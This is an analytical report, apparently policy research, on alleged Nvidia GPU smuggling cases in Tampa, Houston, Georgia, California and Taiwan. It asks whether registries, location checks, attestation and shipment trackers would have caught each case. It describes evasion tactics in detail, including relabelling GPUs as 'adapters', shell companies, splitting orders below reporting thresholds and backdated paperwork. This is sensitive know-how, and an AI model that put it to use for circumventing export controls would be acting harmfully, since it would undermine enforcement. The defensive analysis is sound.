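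The rule's exemption for American-headquartered companies could also attract front companies. A Florida firm might claim to be sending servers to its own data centre in Malaysia for its own use. It would have to meet the reporting requirements, so BIS would at least have a report to check.

Registering domestic sales would burden universities, hospitals and start-ups that don't plan to export anything. If the registry exempted purchases of, say, fewer than 16 GPUs to reduce that burden, a front company could buy 400 GPUs in 27 orders of 15 or fewer and never appear in it. It would be better for sellers to record every sale and for buyers to report where they keep their GPUs only once they hold 16 in total. A laboratory with one eight-GPU server would then have nothing to report, but Janford would have reached the threshold with its second small order.

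### Would Janford have had to name a data centre?

If Janford had registered itself as the final owner, it would have had to say where the GPUs were going. It might instead have called itself a reseller, given a warehouse address, and promised to enter the next buyer later. A registry would therefore need to limit how long a reseller could list stock as unsold.

A 60-day limit would probably have been too slow for the first shipment. If Janford had bought its first A100s on 1 October 2024, the registry entry would have been overdue on 30 November. By then those GPUs could already have been in China, although BIS might still have had time to stop the second shipment if it left in January. A stricter rule would forbid the seller to deliver until the buyer had listed a site in the registry. This would have raised the question of where the GPUs were going on the day of the order, but it would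 also make the registry close to a licensing system for domestic buyers.

A real-estate firm can have a good reason to buy GPUs. Digital Realty, for example, is a property company and one of the world's largest data-centre operators, although its tenants usually bring their own computers. So a registry shouldn't reject a buyer because it has "Realtor" in its name, but someone should ask the buyer which building the GPUs are for.

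Janford could easily have named a plausible location. An A100 draws up to about 400 watts, so 400 of them would need 160 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. If the ten HPE machines had eight H100s each, they would have needed another 100 kilowatts or so. Many commercial data centres rent out that much power to a single customer. An official who checked the power supply at Janford's chosen building would have found it sufficient, though the same check might have exposed Company-1 in the Super Micro case.

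A better check would be to ask the data centre's operator. The registry could list a site as unconfirmed until the operator confirmed that the buyer was a tenant and stated how much power the buyer had rented. Janford could have copied an address from a website, but it would have needed a real contract or an accomplice to get the confirmation.

Janford might have been able to afford the contract. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt per month, 160 kilowatts would cost $32,000 a month. A few months at that rate would have been a modest expense for a group that allegedly received $3.89 million, though it would have reduced the group's profit, which prosecutors haven't made public. Janford could then have left the racks empty, and the operator would still have truthfully confirmed that it was a tenant.

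At that point someone would have had to visit. A visit in Tampa is much easier than an end-use check in Southeast Asia, because BIS has agents in the United States and they don't need another government's cooperation. If all 400 A100s had gone, an agent could have found out by asking to see any one of them. To rule out a replica, the agent would have had to run a program on the GPU.

A false entry could also be useful evidence in court. If Congress made lying to the registry an offence, prosecutors could charge Janford's owners with falsely claiming that GPUs were in Tampa, and would not have to prove that the GPUs had reached China. Singapore's prosecutors have similarly charged buyers with lying to their suppliers.

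### Why ALX would have been easier to notice

ALX allegedly bought much more than Janford. Prosecutors put the chips at "tens of millions" of dollars. If ALX spent $30 million, for example, on eight-GPU servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each, it would have bought 60 to 100 servers, which would have drawn 0.6 to 1 megawatt. It would have been odd for a three-person company with no data centre of its own to register that many GPUs.

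ALX could have avoided this by registering each sale, but it would have had to name a buyer. The freight forwarders on its export declarations move other people's goods, so listing them as the owners of hundreds of GPUs would have looked strange too. Naming its alleged customers in China would have meant admitting to illegal exports. Its best choice would have been to invent a Malaysian cloud company, which would then have needed its own site and confirmation.

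BIS could also have compared the registry with ALX's export declarations. It would have seen that a company that owned controlled GPUs was repeatedly declaring low-technology goods and sending them to freight forwarders in two well-known transit countries. If ALX's 21 shipments were evenly spaced over the 26 months to December 2024, it sent one every five or six weeks. By checking every three months, BIS would have identified ALX after two or three shipments. This assumes that the early shipments contained controlled GPUs, since the Justice Department does not say that every shipment did.

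The same comparison would also have flagged many honest resellers, since owning GPUs and shipping electronics to Singapore are both common. BIS would have had to narrow the list by checking each company's age and size and who received the goods.

The government already had some of this information. Its export records showed the shipments to freight forwarders, and ALX had failed an end-use check in Singapore. A registry would have added a list of the GPUs that ALX owned, which investigators had to piece together from business records. That could have saved months, but only if someone at BIS had been running the comparisons. If the failed end-use check had appeared beside ALX's name, the next American company to receive an order from ALX would have known to call BIS before delivering.

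A registry would not have revealed the mismatch between ALX's supposed customers and the companies that paid it, which was some of the best evidence in the case.

### What ordinary vetting should have caught

Janford's business looked suspicious even without a registry. Greg Kehoe, the United States attorney in Tampa, asked why a local realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand, and called it "a round peg in a square hole". Axelbank's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the company also had a phony address in a Tampa office building. A supplier could have discovered that by visiting the building or calling its manager.

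Ho apparently saw that the name was a problem. Axelbank reported that in May 2025, after the two completed exports, he tried to change it to "Janford AI Solutions Realty". If he had succeeded, a search of past company names would have revealed the change, but a busy salesperson might not have run one.

Vetting can work when the seller wants to know who the end user is. In a separate case, according to the Justice Department, the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand for an order of 600 servers containing its chips. It could not, and the sale fell through.

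Janford's order was different because its supplier, Raymond, was allegedly part of the conspiracy. A compliance form would not have stopped a supplier who already knew where the GPUs were going. If Raymond had entered Janford in the registry as the buyer, Nvidia or BIS could have objected, but he would have had a strong reason to enter another name or leave the sale out.

Leaving the sale out of the registry would have created a problem for Raymond, because the GPUs would have stayed in his company's name. This would have looked normal for a while, since he described himself on LinkedIn as the head of an AI infrastructure company that sold and supported Nvidia equipment, and such a company can reasonably hold stock. But an official could eventually have asked to see the GPUs. Raymond would then have had to produce them or explain where they had gone, which makes a secret sale riskier for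 a dealer. Nvidia could also have refused to supply more until it got an explanation.

Registry entries from any honest vendors who sold to Janford would have been more helpful. Each vendor could have accepted a story about a new line of business, but their entries together would have shown a real-estate firm buying from several vendors at once.

If the indictment is right, Nvidia's own controls did not stop the export of 400 A100s, an older GPU. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Peters that even small second-hand sales of older products receive "strict scrutiny and review", but dealers may have sold these GPUs to each other without Nvidia's knowledge.

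The A100s would also have been the hardest GPUs to register. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, more than two years before the export controls, and many had already been sold before anyone had a reason to track them. Assuming that Nvidia registered them all before their first sale is therefore especially optimistic here. A registry that began in October 2022 would have relied on existing owners to enroll their GPUs, and some might have preferred to sell them without enrolling them.

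### Could the GPUs have run a location check?

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, said the Tampa case showed the need for a law requiring location verification, The Edge Singapore reported. The case is a poor example because the only GPUs that allegedly reached China were A100s, which lack the H100's form of attestation. An A100 could still send messages that indicate roughly where it is, but a landmark server could not be sure which GPU had sent them. The H100s and H200s in the case could have taken part in location checks, but law enforcement intercepted those exports without them.

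The ALX case is a better example. Even early H100s probably had the necessary hardware, but they left the factory before Nvidia had a location service, and someone would have had to install the software later. ALX would not have done so voluntarily, so a check would have worked only if Nvidia had made the update compulsory, for example by refusing to support GPUs that lacked it. Nvidia already says it doesn't support smuggled equipment.

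Suppose Nvidia had built the check into the H100s that ALX shipped in December 2024, and ALX had received them on the first of that month. With the default 60-day grace period, they would have become overdue on 30 January 2025. The alleged exports continued until July, which would have left about six months to stop the remaining shipments.

That date depends on requiring an American buyer's GPUs to report, just as a foreign buyer's would. If only exported GPUs had to report, nobody would have expected replies from GPUs that ALX had bought for use in California, so missing replies would not have been a warning sign. ALX's false export declarations would also have kept BIS from learning that the GPUs had left the country.

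Checking the location of GPUs in the United States would be technically easy. China is more than 8,000 km from Los Angeles, so a GPU that replied to a landmark server in Los Angeles within 50 milliseconds could not be in China, and ordinary internet delays within California are far shorter than that. It would be harder to persuade American companies and laboratories to connect GPUs that they keep offline for security reasons, when most of them have never exported a chip. They might be more willing to accept an occasional inspection in person, and a company with no GPUs left in its office would have found that just as hard to pass.

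## Would tracking have caught the relabelled GPUs in the Houston case?

In Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that led to the Houston prosecutions, federal agents found workers in a New Jersey warehouse covering Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. A location check would have reported nothing from that warehouse, because the GPUs were in boxes without power. But more than three months earlier, it could have flagged the first GPUs that the scheme sent to China. Comparing a registry with customs filings might have been even faster.

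### How Hao Global bought the GPUs

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global near Houston in 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began operating from a vacant office suite to buy GPUs, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Nicholas Ganjei, the United States attorney in Houston, said the company had "virtually no assets or resources", KEDT (2025) reported. More than $50 million in wire transfers with ties to China funded the purchases.

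Hsu agreed to buy over 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives the same figure for completed and attempted exports combined. Fox reports that Hao Global actually bought $60 million worth or more, and Covering Katy News reports that the company paid $53 million, so most of the $160 million was for orders that never went through. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

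The first batch was 60 H100 baseboards, carrying 480 GPUs, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen, The Wire China reported. Hsu inspected the baseboards in North Carolina on 12 November 2024. They left for Singapore on 25 November, described as "Computer Servers", and went on to Hong Kong.

The next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 more baseboards. This time Hsu said they were for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February.

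The scheme continued after the Atlanta detention, and on 14 March Hao Global arranged another pickup from Lenovo's distribution centre. The complaints against Yuan and Gong don't explain why Lenovo was still supplying it. BIS may not have told Lenovo about Atlanta, or may have wanted to see where the next GPUs went. If the first batch was the only one to reach China before the detention, as The Wire China's account suggests, roughly $39 million of the $50 million worth of chips reached China afterwards.

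### How GPUs became "adapters"

After Atlanta, Hsu switched to a network of warehouses around New York. Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who owned a small IT company in Brooklyn, allegedly ran the relabelling there. In the sworn complaint against Gong, Christopher O'Neill, a second Commerce Department agent, alleges that Gong sent workers to warehouses through an encrypted group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One member of the chat asked for measurements of a GPU so that two new labels would cover "the barcode and NVIDIA trademark".

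The new labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN and a fictitious model number. Other labels, on the outside of the boxes, had new serial numbers and QR codes and listed the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Someone had also taped over the anti-tampering tape. On 29 April a member of the chat reported finishing all 60 of that day's units, which were apparently baseboards. At the price Hsu paid for the first batch, 60 baseboards would be worth almost $11 million.

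A shipping company in New York then filed export declarations for adapters from 12 March to 13 May 2025. It marked them "no license required" and left the export classification blank. The ultimate destination was an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. Fox believes that at least one of the shipments contained Nvidia GPUs and went to Hong Kong.

### How agents found the warehouse

On 10 May 2025 agents received information about pallets of GPUs in New Jersey that were bound for China. The source isn't publicly known. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the work on verification methods, told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", and argued for rewarding people who do this.

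A representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told agents that it held 14 pallets and expected 26 more. Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour there. One worker said that they were changing the labels for "export purposes" and that they probably shouldn't discuss the export problems. On 13 May agents removed the goods, which were worth more than $30 million.

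The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the GPUs. One of their associates offered $1 million for them, on condition of an inspection first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them company employees, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. On 27 May the inspectors opened every box and checked its contents against photographs and an inventory while undercover agents watched. This inspection was more thorough than the August audit in the Super Micro case because the people paying for it wanted to know what was in the boxes.

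The $1 million arrived in a bank account the government had set up. The next morning, three trucks came to collect the goods, and BIS agents arrived and detained everything.

### Where the prosecutions stand

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026. The Wire China's article of 1 March mentions the plea but no sentence.

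Yuan and Gong had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston at that time. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate the export-control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries up to 10. Hsu's plea doesn't prove the allegations against them. The U.S. Department of Justice says they conspired "independently" with employees of the Hong Kong logistics company and a related Chinese technology company.

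### When would a location check have raised a flag?

The table gives the date each group of GPUs would have become overdue. Lenovo handed over the first batch some time between Hsu's inspection and the flight to Singapore, so that batch has two possible starting dates. The dates for the New Jersey goods come from a timeline that Yuan's associates allegedly drew up after BIS detained the goods.

| GPUs | Start of grace period | Overdue after 14 days | Overdue after 60 days | Overdue after 90 days |
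|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, earliest start | 12 November 2024 | 26 November 2024 | 11 January 2025 | 10 February 2025 |
| First batch, latest start | 25 November 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 | 23 February 2025 |
| Hao Global's March pickup | 14 March 2025 | 28 March 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 12 June 2025 |
| First of the New Jersey goods | 30 April 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 29 June 2025 | 29 July 2025 |

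With the default 60-day deadline, the first batch would have been overdue in January, at least a month before BIS stopped the Atlanta shipment. If the batch had been flagged on 11 January, Lenovo could have refused Hsu's deposit on the next 300 baseboards. A flag on 24 January would have come after Lenovo took the deposit, but it could still have kept the baseboards. This assumes that GPUs sold for use in the United States also had to report.

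A 90-day grace period would have removed most of that advantage, though there is a case for allowing one here. A baseboard can't run until someone fits it into a server with processors, power supplies and cooling, so even an honest buyer of baseboards needs more time than a buyer of complete servers. But Lenovo could also have asked Hao Global who was going to build the servers, which a company with a vacant office would have struggled to answer.

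Tracking could have shown a GPU abroad sooner, perhaps in December, but only if the buyer in Shenzhen had carelessly let it respond to a landmark server in nearby Hong Kong.

The GPUs that Hao Global collected in March would have become overdue for a location check on 13 May, the day agents emptied the New Jersey warehouse, so the check would have been no faster than the informant for that batch.

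The events in Atlanta also show that a January flag might have changed little. On 24 February BIS had the baseboards and their false paperwork, which were much better evidence than a missing report, yet Hao Global was still able to arrange another pickup 18 days later. A flag would have had to reach Lenovo and block the next delivery to stop the remaining $39 million worth of chips.

### Why the boxed GPUs would have reported nothing

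The boxed GPUs in New Jersey would have sent no signal, whether they were being stored for a smuggler or for an honest customer whose data centre had not yet opened.

The GPUs would not have stopped reporting for long enough to raise a flag, either. Agents removed them on 13 May, 13 days after the first delivery, so even a 14-day grace period would not have run out. Gong's workers could allegedly relabel 60 baseboards in a day, so without the informant the GPUs would probably have reached Hong Kong in May, about a month before the default flag.

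Plugging in the GPUs would not have helped. A location check would have shown them in New Jersey until they were on a plane, which would have supported the buyers' claim to suppliers that some of the goods were for American customers.

### What a new label can and cannot hide

If BIS had a registry that identified GPUs by the serial numbers on their labels, an officer who scanned a SANDKYAN barcode would have found no entry. This would not have looked suspicious, since a registry of AI chips wouldn't list adapters. The entry for the real serial number would still have shown the GPU at its owner's American address. Gong's workers only had to cover the original labels, whereas the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly needed the original stickers for their dummy servers.

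The relabelling made some of the goods hard to identify even for the agents who seized them. Fox's list of detained items includes 23 Nvidia baseboards whose part and model were unknown "due to label modifications".

Relabelling a GPU doesn't change the identity stored inside the chip. If the 23 baseboards carried H100s or H200s, an attestation test would have identified each GPU, and the registry would have shown its model, first buyer and last recorded owner. The test couldn't have identified the A100s in the warehouse. Nvidia's management software can read a serial number from an A100, but without attestation an officer would have to trust that nobody had altered the number.

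Running the test on a baseboard requires a compatible server and enough power for eight H200s, which draw 5.6 kilowatts at 700 watts each. BIS could keep a few such servers near the busiest cargo airports and bring suspicious goods to them. This would be practical for a few dozen baseboards but not for every pallet described as adapters.

An officer usually wouldn't need the test to see that something was wrong. A baseboard with eight large processors does not look like an adapter, and the undercover agent recognised the goods as Nvidia's after the workers opened the boxes. The relabelling hid the GPUs from people who read only the paperwork and the outside of the box, so BIS mainly needed a reason to open the right box.

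### Matching a registry with customs filings

A registry could have supplied that reason if BIS had compared its entries with export declarations. Comparing company names is easiest and would have worked best on the first batch. The registry would have listed Hao Global as the owner of 480 H100s for an American user. If the export declaration for the "Computer Servers" was also in Hao Global's name, BIS could have seen on 25 November that the company was sending computer equipment to Singapore. That is at least 47 days before the location check would have flagged anything, and possibly before the GPUs reached Hong Kong.

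In the spring, the names would no longer have matched. The declarations for the Canadian shipments listed a Colorado company as the exporter, and that company wouldn't have had any GPUs in the registry. When agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and they found no valid bank account or business activity. So anyone willing to register another shell company can defeat a comparison by name.

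Delivery addresses are harder to fake, because the smugglers need the goods to arrive. Two bills of lading in the New Jersey warehouse showed deliveries from a Massachusetts reseller, and an invoice in the warehouse was for 100 H200s that an Australian company had bought, supposedly for use in Australia. If every seller had recorded where it sent its GPUs, BIS might have noticed GPUs with different owners going to the same small warehouse. Honest freight companies also receive GPUs with different owners, so BIS would have needed to ask where the goods went next. The records would also have lacked a delivery address for goods that customers collected themselves, as Hao Global did from Lenovo.

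Matching quantities can also reveal relabelled GPUs. The best example is a separate shipment of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, which Yuan's company allegedly stored in its Virginia office. The Massachusetts reseller had sold them to a company in Singapore. In June 2025 the shipping papers listed the reseller as the exporter of 85 "PCIE Modules" to Taiwan. With a registry, BIS could have compared the recorded sale of 85 controlled GPUs with the same seller's export of 85 vaguely described computer parts. Smugglers who expected this check would split the shipment or add some real adapters, but they would have to do so every time.

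BIS could have found some of the warning signs without any registry. The New York shipping company's declarations gave an air freight facility as the ultimate destination of computer parts, although freight facilities send goods on to somewhere else. A bill of lading from mid-March listed three pallets of "adapter groups" with the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient, which conflicts with declarations that gave a destination in Toronto. Comparing carriers' data with export declarations, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, could have exposed this two months before the informant did. Agents searched the shipping company's declarations only in May, after they had found the warehouse.

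These comparisons would also have flagged honest exporters who made mistakes on a form, and nobody has published an estimate of how many. BIS would probably have had to combine several signs, such as a blank classification, a new exporter and a freight terminal as the destination, before sending anyone to open a box.

### What a shipment tracker would have shown

A tracker would have been most useful on the first batch. Hsu had said the GPUs were for an American user, so the first position report from Singapore would have contradicted him. That report could have come within a day or so of the flight on 25 November, whatever name was on the export declaration. But Lenovo thought it was making an ordinary domestic sale, so it would have included a tracker only if it put one in every shipment.

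Investigators would have learned less from a tracker on the 32 baseboards stopped in Atlanta. Hsu had said they were going to Thailand, and a shipment to Thailand could pass through an American airport, so its location would not have looked wrong until it landed in a country other than Thailand.

In New Jersey the workers opened the packaging to reach the labels on the baseboards and individual GPUs, so they would probably have found a tracker in the box. A bare baseboard also has fewer hiding places than a complete server. The tracker's last position before they removed it would still have been the warehouse. If trackers from several sellers' shipments had all stopped there, BIS would have had the address without an informant.

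The 85 A100s give some idea of what following a shipment can achieve. An employee of Yuan's company who was cooperating with investigators told agents about the GPUs on 28 May, removed their Nvidia labels as instructed, and gave the labels to the agents. Yuan allegedly didn't want false labels put on instead, because they might look suspicious. After a logistics company collected the GPUs on 2 June, agents traced them to a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said it handled only imports. By then someone had labelled the GPUs "Contactor controllers".

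The packing slip named a company in Germany that Fox says an employee of the Shenzhen technology company had registered. After the agents' visit the paperwork changed, and by 6 June the GPUs were booked on a flight to Taiwan. A tracker would have shown the pallet in New Jersey throughout, but not its new destination. Agents learned the destination by requesting the shipping records, and BIS detained the GPUs before the flight.

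### Could the owners have explained the GPUs away?

Once BIS had the New Jersey goods, the people who wanted them back allegedly tried to invent a lawful purchase. In June 2025 they exchanged plans to make it look as if a Singapore company or a second Colorado company had supplied Yuan's firm. One document described the Colorado company as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS" and suggested building it a simple website. It added that they would have to fill in the missing contracts, purchase orders and invoices. Yuan allegedly warned that the dates on some documents were wrong and that BIS would have doubts.

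A registry would have made this much harder. If every sale had to be registered when it took place, the group could not have used a contract written in June to establish who owned the GPUs in April. The registry would have shown whether Yuan's firm was listed before the agents came. The group could still have entered a false owner from the start, but it would have had to choose its story before knowing what BIS would ask.

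The proposed end use would have been more of a problem for a location check. The group planned to describe the H200 cards as a stockpile for maintenance in the United States. Spare GPUs normally sit in boxes, so the group would have had an excuse for missed checks long after any grace period had ended.

An investigator could have tested the excuse by estimating how large a fleet would need that many spares. The group's document mentions 100 H200 cards. If data centres replace about 0.45 percent of their GPUs a year, the rate in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 100 spares would cover a year's replacements in a fleet of about 22,000. BIS could have asked the owner where those 22,000 GPUs were and whether they were responding to location checks.

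## Would tracking have helped in the Taiwanese case and the other 2026 prosecutions?

Three cases brought in 2026 differ in how far the servers got. Taiwanese prosecutors say that 74 of 130 servers reached China and the rest never left Taiwan. Three men charged in Georgia allegedly ordered 750 servers and received none. Greg Lui, a California reseller, allegedly got more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Tracking could have made the biggest difference in Lui's case, but it would have added nothing in Georgia, where the suppliers' vetting stopped the order.

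### How the servers allegedly left Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people. According to Taipei Times (2026), eight face charges of breach of trust and document forgery over the exports, while the ninth allegedly siphoned funds from a distributor involved in the deals. The eight include one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Super Micro's. Some headlines mention only eight defendants because the ninth's case is separate.

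Breach of trust is the crime of betraying someone whose affairs you manage, such as an employer. A court can convict someone of breach of trust or forgery without finding that anyone broke American export rules. As in Singapore, prosecutors can win by proving dishonesty in the supply chain.

The servers, which Super Micro built around Nvidia's B300 GPUs, allegedly passed through a distributor and other Taiwanese firms to buyers in China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes three deals, for two, 64 and 64 servers. Stan (2026) reported in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* that the paperwork falsely showed all 130 staying in Taiwan. Some defendants also allegedly made fake websites.

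The sellers' rules should have exposed this. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) cites a prosecutors' document saying that staff must visit any client who buys more than eight high-end AI servers. That rule covered both orders for 64 servers but not the order for two. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, 64 of these servers need about 0.9 megawatts, so an honest visitor would have noticed if the client had no data centre.

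But prosecutors accuse people on the sellers' side. They allege that an Nvidia manager named Chang, who was supposed to stop bad sales, was the "key figure" who authorised the release of the GPUs. They want the maximum five-year sentence for Chang and three other defendants. (This is not Ruei-Tsang Chang, the fugitive in the New York case, who worked for Super Micro.)

The table follows the prosecutors' account of where the servers went, and assumes eight GPUs in each.

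| Servers | GPUs | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | Went to China through Indonesia |
| 16 | 128 | Went directly to China |
| 8 | 64 | Went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then mainland China |
| 56 | 448 | Stayed in Taiwan, where the authorities seized them |

The case became public in May, when authorities detained three people. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports that the suspects allegedly gave customs a false description of the goods and a false destination in Northeast Asia. At the time, prosecutors said more than ten servers, worth about $312,500 each, had reached Hong Kong through a third location. At that price, all 130 servers would be worth about $41 million, and the 74 that allegedly reached China about $23 million.

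### Why did 56 servers stay behind?

The first two deals total 66 servers, the same number that went through Indonesia or directly to China. The third deal was for 64, which matches the eight sent through Japan plus the 56 that stayed. If the servers were divided this way, as the matching totals suggest, the first two deals succeeded completely, and investigators stepped in after only eight servers from the third had left.

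Super Micro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. The company probably provided useful records, but its statement doesn't establish who first noticed the scheme. Super Micro also had good reason to stress its cooperation while Liaw, its co-founder, was awaiting trial in New York.

Whoever noticed it, the authorities saved 56 servers without a location check. Tracking would have improved on that result only if it had saved some of the other 74.

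A location check could not have told the two groups apart, since neither would have responded. But after the seizure, investigators could have run an attestation test on the 56 servers, checked their 448 GPUs against a registry, and given Nvidia a list of the 592 that were missing. Nvidia could then have refused to support those GPUs, although their owners in China could have kept using them.

### Could the first servers have saved the rest?

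Switching on the first server in China would probably not have raised a flag until the grace period ran out, because its owner could have blocked the check.

How many servers that flag could have stopped depends on the time between the deals. Servers with B300s began shipping in quantity around September 2025, and the detentions came in May 2026, so the scheme probably took place within about eight months. The table shows how many servers a flag on the first two could still have stopped, assuming that the two-server deal came first, the three deals were evenly spaced, and the servers in each deal arrived in a single delivery.

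| Time between deals | 14-day grace period | 60-day grace period | 90-day grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 days | 128 | 64 | 0 |
| 100 days | 128 | 128 | 128 |

Stopping only the third deal would have kept 64 servers out of China, but the authorities kept out 56 of those anyway, so the gain would have been only eight. Stopping the second deal as well would have kept out 72 more servers than the authorities did.

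That larger gain depends on someone taking two unresponsive servers seriously. An honest company might easily buy two servers to try out and leave them in their boxes for a couple of months. Nvidia would have had a much stronger reason to act once the second deal's 512 GPUs were overdue. But with the default 60-day grace period, they would have been overdue before the third delivery only if the second and third deals were more than 60 days apart. Even then, acting would have stopped only the eight servers that went through Japan.

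Nvidia could have avoided the wait by making the second sale conditional on the first two servers responding from Taiwan. An honest buyer would only have had to plug in two machines before receiving another 64. A dishonest buyer could have met the condition by keeping those two servers in Taiwan, at a cost of about $625,000. Nvidia would then have needed a similar condition for the third sale, requiring the buyer to show 64 working servers.

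Tracking would also have helped only if the result went to someone outside the local sales offices. Chang allegedly had the authority to release the GPUs, and could have told colleagues that the client's data centre was running late. Someone at Nvidia's headquarters who saw only that no GPU had responded might have been harder to persuade.

### What could a B300 have run in 2026?

The B300 is a Blackwell chip, so it could prove its identity, and Fleet Intelligence was already available as optional software. In early 2026, Nvidia could therefore have required buyers of B300s in Taiwan to install the software and send it the reports. Nvidia did not introduce its requirement for neoclouds until three months after the Keelung indictment, and the alleged buyers had no reason to install the software voluntarily.

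A secure timing check would have been harder to set up in Taiwan than in Malaysia or Singapore, because China is so close. A GPU in Taipei would have had to reply to a local landmark server in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou. Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, is roughly 300 km from Taipei, so a GPU there would need at least 3 milliseconds to reply to the same server over ordinary fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a 3-millisecond reply could come from up to 450 km away, so the check could not rule out a long stretch of the Chinese coast.

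Landmark servers in several Taiwanese cities, or inside the larger data centres, would have reduced the problem. Even the rougher check would have been useful, because a GPU in Shanghai, almost 700 km from Taipei, could not have responded within 3 milliseconds. To pass it, smugglers would have had to keep their servers in the part of China nearest Taiwan and pay for an unusually direct connection.

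A shipment tracker would have been simpler and faster. According to the paperwork, the servers would stay in Taiwan, so a single position report from Indonesia, Japan or Hong Kong would have contradicted it. A mobile-network tracker would have lost its signal at sea, but it could have reported again when the ship reached port, days after departure instead of two months after delivery. If Super Micro had hidden trackers in a few servers from the second deal, it might have learned about the diversion in time to stop the third. The company would have had to keep the plan from the two employees whom prosecutors later charged.

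A registry would have added less at the time of the sale, because it would have listed a Taiwanese owner and site for all 130 servers, as the false paperwork did. Taiwan's customs service could have used it to spot a registered owner of B300s exporting something else by sea, but only if the exporter used the same name as the buyer and Taiwan had access to the data. BIS's new licence requirement wouldn't have covered the declared sale, since Taiwan is not among the five countries it lists.

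### The Thai orders that vetting stopped

The Georgia case concerns Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, they began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. That October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, and signed a document certifying that the servers were not going to China. He paid over $20 million in January 2024.

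While emailing the server maker about a compliance review, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the conversation. The company noticed that Zheng's business was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was included.

The chipmaker did its own review in early February and could not verify the end user in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that employees' suspicions led the server maker to hold the order and refund the money. The Justice Department names neither company, but CRN says they are probably Nvidia and Super Micro, partly based on a server model number in the purchase order. Neither company faces charges.

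The size of the order is unclear. CRN describes a purchase order for 232 servers worth $61.8 million, dated 29 December 2023, which may be part of the October order or a smaller replacement. English tried again in April 2024 with a different Thai company, but that deal also failed. The Justice Department says he asked for 500 servers, while CRN says 500 H100 GPUs.

Tracking would have added nothing here. The group never received a GPU, so location checks and trackers would have had nothing to detect. A registry would have had no history for a new Thai buyer, and the sellers already knew the two facts that mattered: one of the people behind the order ran a company in China, and nobody could confirm that the supposed user was real.

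BIS also received an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others. The tip may explain how the investigation began, but according to published accounts, the suppliers stopped the first order. Much of the other evidence came from Kelly's phone, which border officers detained at Newark airport in February 2026. It contained a group chat called "GPU Partnership", in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China in a sales message. Prosecutors charged the three men by criminal complaint on 20 March 2026, although CRN calls the document an indictment. The men surrendered or appeared before a judge later that month, when the charges were still unproven.

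Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence "works well". That fairly describes what happened to these orders, but it is weaker as general evidence because Nvidia was citing an attempt it had caught. In October, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that American officials had pointed to gaps in the company's checks. The Keelung indictment describes one possible gap, a reviewer who wants the sale to go through.

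### Greg Lui and the 27 servers

Lui has been charged but not convicted, although reports disagree on this. A federal grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) and Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). The confusion may come from articles such as Hart's *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (2026), whose summary mentions a Super Micro contractor's conviction while the text describes Lui's indictment. The contractor who pleaded guilty that month was Sun.

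The published allegations do not link Lui to Liaw, Chang and Sun or to the defendants in Georgia and Taiwan. Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, advertised Super Micro servers on its website but also listed a Dell server. Prosecutors have not said who made the servers in the indictment.

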